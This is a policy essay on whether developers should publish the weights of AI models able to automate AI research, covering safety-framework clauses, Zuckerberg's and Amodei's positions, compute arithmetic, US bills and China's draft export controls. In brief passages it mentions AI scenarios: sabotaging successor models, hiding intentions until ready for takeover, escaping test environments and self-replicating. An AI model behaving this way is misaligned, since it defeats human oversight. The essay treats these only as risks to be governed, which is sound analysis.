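The argument doesn't support publishing a model that can automate research. Its reason for tolerating open weights is that open models are well behind, which would stop being true if a leading company released its best internal model. The argument is also about current models. In an interview released the day after the post, Harris said that people at the leading companies expect AI to start building better AI by itself within 3 to 12 months. His report is secondhand and the forecast may be wrong. But if this happened in six months and open models were six to twelve months behind, they would reach the same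 point 12 to 18 months after danielms wrote.

Stopping the leaders would also make open models matter more. If only the frontier companies stopped, followers could catch up within about a year and then keep going. A stop would have to cover the followers too, and it would be hard to enforce against people who already had capable weights.

Others think open models are dangerous even without recursive self-improvement. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that the guardrails companies rely on offer little or no defence in open models, and that many developers include few of them. danielms could accept this, having allowed in the post that other measures are sometimes useful. The disagreement is then about which danger deserves attention first.

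Whether release stops mattering depends on how close recursive self-improvement is. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology helps people make better versions of it, from "strong recursion", in which it plans and builds its own successor. Its author sees ample evidence of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong recursion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. If they are right, hacking and weapons may be the more immediate problems, and open models already contribute to hacking.

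### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework includes a form of the diffusion argument. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a risk area, including AI self-improvement, if it can confirm that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

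An open release is an obvious way to trigger this clause, because nobody can keep safeguards on downloaded copies. If another developer published the weights of a model that was High in self-improvement, OpenAI could consider weaker controls on its own models. OpenAI could use the clause to justify looser filters on a hosted model much more easily than publishing weights. Two sets of public weights are about equally unprotected, so OpenAI could hardly claim that its own release was more protective.

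Anthropic takes its rivals into account more broadly than OpenAI does. OpenAI must confirm that a competitor has acted before it relaxes a requirement, while Anthropic can fall short of the standard it recommends for the whole industry without any such event. Its current policy does not promise to meet that standard alone.

Both companies reasonably worry that costly safeguards achieve little if a careless rival offers the same ability. But weaker protection can also help rivals get that ability sooner. If several developers relax their weight security because one competitor has, thieves have more places to steal a research-capable model from, and the first public copy may appear earlier.

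## Open weights, concentrated power and proposed limits

A developer might also publish its best model because it thinks secrecy is more dangerous. If only one company has a model that can do AI research, it may pull so far ahead that no rival, customer or government can restrain it. This is a serious worry, but power over AI research depends on chips as well as weights, and publishing a model doesn't give anyone more chips.

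### The case against keeping models private

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg doubts that anyone can build a single superintelligence that is good for everybody, because people want conflicting things and the system would have to favour some of them. He would rather rely on a balance of power. He thinks that if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but that if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. On this view, the "most dangerous scenario" is that leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons.

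METR's study of Anthropic gives this worry some support, since part of the acceleration was in unreleased models. A company in that position could get well ahead before outsiders knew.

The July letter from the technology industry also warns about concentration. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the full text and a list of signatories, which had grown to more than 200. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models aren't inherently safe either, since these can be breached by intruders and can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They add that if everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. The letter doesn't discuss automated AI research, and it mentions "self-improving models" only as something that companies could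 own and profit from.

Open weights let outside safety researchers trace a model's internal calculations, retrain it to see whether a safeguard survives, and repeat one another's experiments. They also help defenders against cyberattacks, and Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face's use of open models after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

However, these reasons support publishing capable models, not necessarily the most capable ones. A researcher can learn a lot about a safeguard from a year-old model, and Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2, which was several months behind the best closed models. The argument about power requires more capable models than these, because a rival can hardly check the leader with a model that is far behind.

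### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei responded to the letter in late July on Anthropic's website. Some people had accused the company of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei said Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he considers capable open models potentially riskier than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

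He also doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while building a defence would take years.

Amodei proposes three measures instead of a ban: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, deterring industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thinks the tests should settle whether open models are riskier than closed ones. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to agree to them.

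The tests he lists cover hacking, biology and alignment. An alignment test might detect a model that sabotages its successors, but not one that faithfully helps a hostile laboratory. His chip controls would do more to limit what a recipient could do with a research-capable model.

Amodei's point about withdrawal also matters for slowing AI development, which his reply doesn't discuss. If a company hosts the only copy of a model, a government can order the company to stop using it to build a successor. Once the weights are public, the government would have to find every group with a copy and enough chips to do this, including groups in other countries. A slowdown would then depend on many more people agreeing to it.

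Zuckerberg and Amodei both fear that someone will keep a powerful model secret. Zuckerberg has a leading company in mind, while Amodei writes that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Publishing American weights would help with Zuckerberg's concern but could make Amodei's worse, because China would have the American model and could still keep its own private.

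### Do weights without compute restore a balance?

Zuckerberg's argument can be tested against his own claim that a self-improving system could in theory get 100 or more times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. Such a system could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute.

Suppose a company has a share *s* of the world's compute and its system gets *m* times as much useful work from each chip as everyone else's. Its strength relative to the rest of the world combined is

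*s* × *m* / (1 − *s*).

A company with 5% of the compute and a hundredfold advantage has 0.05 × 100 / 0.95, or about 5.3, times as much effective compute as everyone else combined. If it publishes the weights and everyone gets the same hundredfold gain, the ratio falls to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05, so on these assumptions publication completely restores the original balance.

But the company will probably keep improving its private model. If its efficiency doubles every two months and it publishes weights that are six months old, it is still eight times as efficient as people using them, and its relative strength is 0.42. If the weights are a year old, it is 64 times as efficient and outweighs everyone else again, at 3.4. The company would therefore have to publish frequently and hold little back. Some of the efficiency might also come from software that the company doesn't release.

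Publication also multiplies everyone's strength by the same factor, so it doesn't change differences in compute. Suppose a university has 0.001% of the world's compute. Before the release, the company is 500,000 times as strong as the university, and afterwards it is still 5,000 times as strong. Releasing the weights alone can restore a rough balance between the company and other organizations with large data centres, but not between the company and individuals, whom Zuckerberg most wants to empower.

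CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* argues that compute is already the deciding factor, now that Chinese and American models are nearing parity. An article in the legal publication Lawfare calls open weights useless without the technology around them, and compares them to the subsidized telecom equipment that China once supplied to poorer countries. "Useless" is too strong, since people can rent chips. But they then depend on a cloud company instead of a model developer, so open weights only partly free them from concentrated power.

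By the same arithmetic, publishing a model that can improve itself is dangerous. Suppose everyone has the weights, and one recipient with 2% of the world's compute lets its copy improve itself until it is 100 times as efficient as the released version. That recipient would then have about twice the strength of everyone else combined. With that gain, anyone with slightly more than 1% of the compute could become the single dominant power that Zuckerberg fears. Before the release, only the original company could have done this with that model.

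Other recipients might improve their copies just as fast, which would preserve the balance of power. Zuckerberg expects pressure to do so, because any laboratory that doesn't devote substantial compute to self-improvement will fall behind. But the balance would then depend on many organizations running self-improving systems at once, which raises the chance that at least one of them loses control.

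Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, is somewhat reassured that people with a model's open weights can currently use the model but not improve on it. He says it would be scarier if each of them could be their own frontier laboratory. A model that could automate research would bring recipients with enough compute closer to being able to do this.

Zuckerberg's main remedy is for Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies to build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of it to goals that people choose. Meta would deliver much of this compute as a service, with free versions and an auction for extra capacity. The plan doesn't require Meta to publish its best weights, and Zuckerberg promises only "some" open models. It would spread the use of AI widely but leave the companies that own the compute in control of it.

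Publishing weights would therefore help most if several organizations had similar amounts of compute but one had a much better model. Those able to catch up by using the weights might include hostile states, so whether publication makes the world safer depends heavily on who has the chips.

### Distillation and the lead over China

Zuckerberg wants the law to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", including the outputs of other models. He thinks American open models can't lead without it. The July letter is more cautious. It defends distillation as a normal technique but accepts that unlawful ways of extracting value from closed models need targeted legal remedies. Amodei also supports such remedies. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones but can't help them catch up or pull ahead.

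If rivals are allowed to distil hosted models, training their own models on the outputs, they can narrow a leader's advantage without having its weights. This weakens the case for publishing a research-capable model as a check on its developer. Distillation doesn't help if the developer keeps the model entirely internal, because rivals have no outputs to train on. Offering such a model to customers would be a smaller step than publishing it and would remove part of the secrecy Zuckerberg objects to.

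Zuckerberg also supports export controls on chips, so he evidently doesn't want the United States and China to be evenly matched. He calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". Publishing the weights of a leading American model would give that advantage away to everyone, including Chinese developers. Meta could avoid this by publishing only models well behind its best, but those would do little to check whoever is ahead.

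### American proposals

The proposals in Washington differ in whether they deal with open weights, with research ability, or with neither.

| Proposal | Main effect | Open weights | AI research ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing framework | Gives the government early access to some models | Exempt, according to press reports | Hacking ability is the trigger |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Promotes American open models and assesses foreign ones | Main subject | Could fall under "other" security risks |
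| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Tracks and tests automated AI research | No specific rule in the sponsors' summary | Main subject |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced development | No specific rule in the sponsors' summary | Probably within the pause |

The testing framework comes from an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies must use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered". Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing a covered model to trusted partners. The order doesn't authorize mandatory licences.

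The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports, citing unnamed sources, that officials told American companies on 4 August that the White House framework for testing AI models would not apply to Chinese open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that American open-weight models are also exempt. The White House had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check its wording.

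It makes practical sense to exempt Chinese models, because a voluntary American scheme can't make Moonshot submit anything. CAISI tested Kimi K3 anyway, before its weights were public. It makes less sense to exempt American open models, because the weeks before publication are the last chance to find a reason to keep the weights private. The framework covers hacking ability, so even without the exemption it could miss a model that was excellent at research but mediocre at hacking.

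A House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 1 September, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The bill would direct the Commerce Department to help American open models win users and to publish assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries, covering matters such as censorship, data security and help with weapons. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, from Chinese state media, calls this a double standard. The complaint is fair on research ability, because a hostile state could download an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

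The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is the most relevant of the four. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes federal evaluations before deployment that would directly test whether a model can do AI research on its own. CAISI could also request companies' internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work no human reviewed. This would reduce secrecy without publishing any weights. But the summary describes no power to stop a release, and the evaluators would work through testing agreements with the companies. The companies' figures, like their own thresholds, would also be a poor guide to a model's effect outside those companies.

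The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announced it on 3 September as forthcoming legislation. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That wording suits open-weight models, because recipients can retrain them. It is less clear whether it would cover a model that needs a year of automated research to produce something superhuman. The bill would also create an agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but the agency could not do this once people had downloaded copies, so the ban would have to work before release.

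Other proposals fall between a ban and unrestricted release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness that depend on rigorous risk assessment. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes letting companies cooperate on security without antitrust liability if they promise regular open releases. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The institute wants these models to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, so successful releases would outperform existing open models on some tasks. The evaluation would therefore need to test their ability to do AI research.

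### China's draft export controls

China may restrict open releases before the United States does. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed requiring export licences for the weights of advanced models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would need a licence if it had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or ranked in the global top ten on a measure such as performance or usage. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, already had enough parameters. No Chinese model released by 20 October met the training condition, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount.

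China's proposed export controls don't cover weights that are already public, which gives companies a reason to publish new models before the rule takes effect. The government may also be lenient afterwards. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source AI exports would get streamlined treatment, such as automatic licences. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether the scheme would be mostly paperwork or a real means of control.

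None of the conditions measures AI research ability, but a Chinese model that could automate research would almost certainly rank in the top ten on at least one measure. The draft also covers source code and methods for improving training, which a recipient would need to build a successor. Colville lists a separate outright ban on exporting AI with strong hacking abilities, including the ability to escape test environments and self-replicate.

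China's Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. Either motive could lead Beijing to keep its best models at home.

Chinese policy had been moving in this direction for some months. Reuters reported in July that the ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release (CNAS, 2026). Nine days later, Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that he also called for security and for measures against loss of control, and concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance these aims. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) expected Beijing to release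 basic models freely, review frontier ones and keep the most sensitive for domestic use. After the draft appeared, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington research institute CNAS, called it a sign of a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights.

If Beijing keeps its best models at home, the balance-of-power argument becomes more urgent and harder to act on. People outside China would lose their best open alternatives to the leading American companies. American developers could publish replacements, but China could download them while keeping its own models private.

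### Could a government enforce a ban?

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A ban is easier to enforce before a release, when the government has to deal only with the few known companies able to train a leading model. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Washington could pass a similar law for American companies but couldn't enforce it on Moonshot, which is Chinese.

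Cheung and Wang say the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. A US export rule from January 2025, since rescinded, explicitly exempted them. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the government's reasoning at the time that the benefits "currently outweigh the risks", wording that left room to reconsider if models became more dangerous.

After a release, a government could forbid businesses to use the model, as some American officials have considered for Chinese models. Amodei thinks this would do nothing about misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Restricting large-scale hosting would probably work better for a research-capable model, since a cloud company could notice and report a customer renting enough chips to run thousands of agents. Governments can therefore slow those who hold the model to some extent,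 but mostly those who rent or import their chips, and a state with its own data centres could keep running it.

Restrictions on closed models can also make open ones more attractive. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department imposed export controls, later reversed, on Claude Fable 5. Lawfare reports that Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a model any company could download and run regardless of borders.

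Alexander would rather not put political effort into a ban now. He expects governments to impose one after the first serious incident of hacking or bioterrorism, and thinks it is acceptable for them to wait because early incidents would probably be small. He makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. Automated research might not give a clear warning either. The first sign could be unusually fast progress in somebody's data centre, before anyone had been hurt, and by then a ban could not recall the weights that made it possible.
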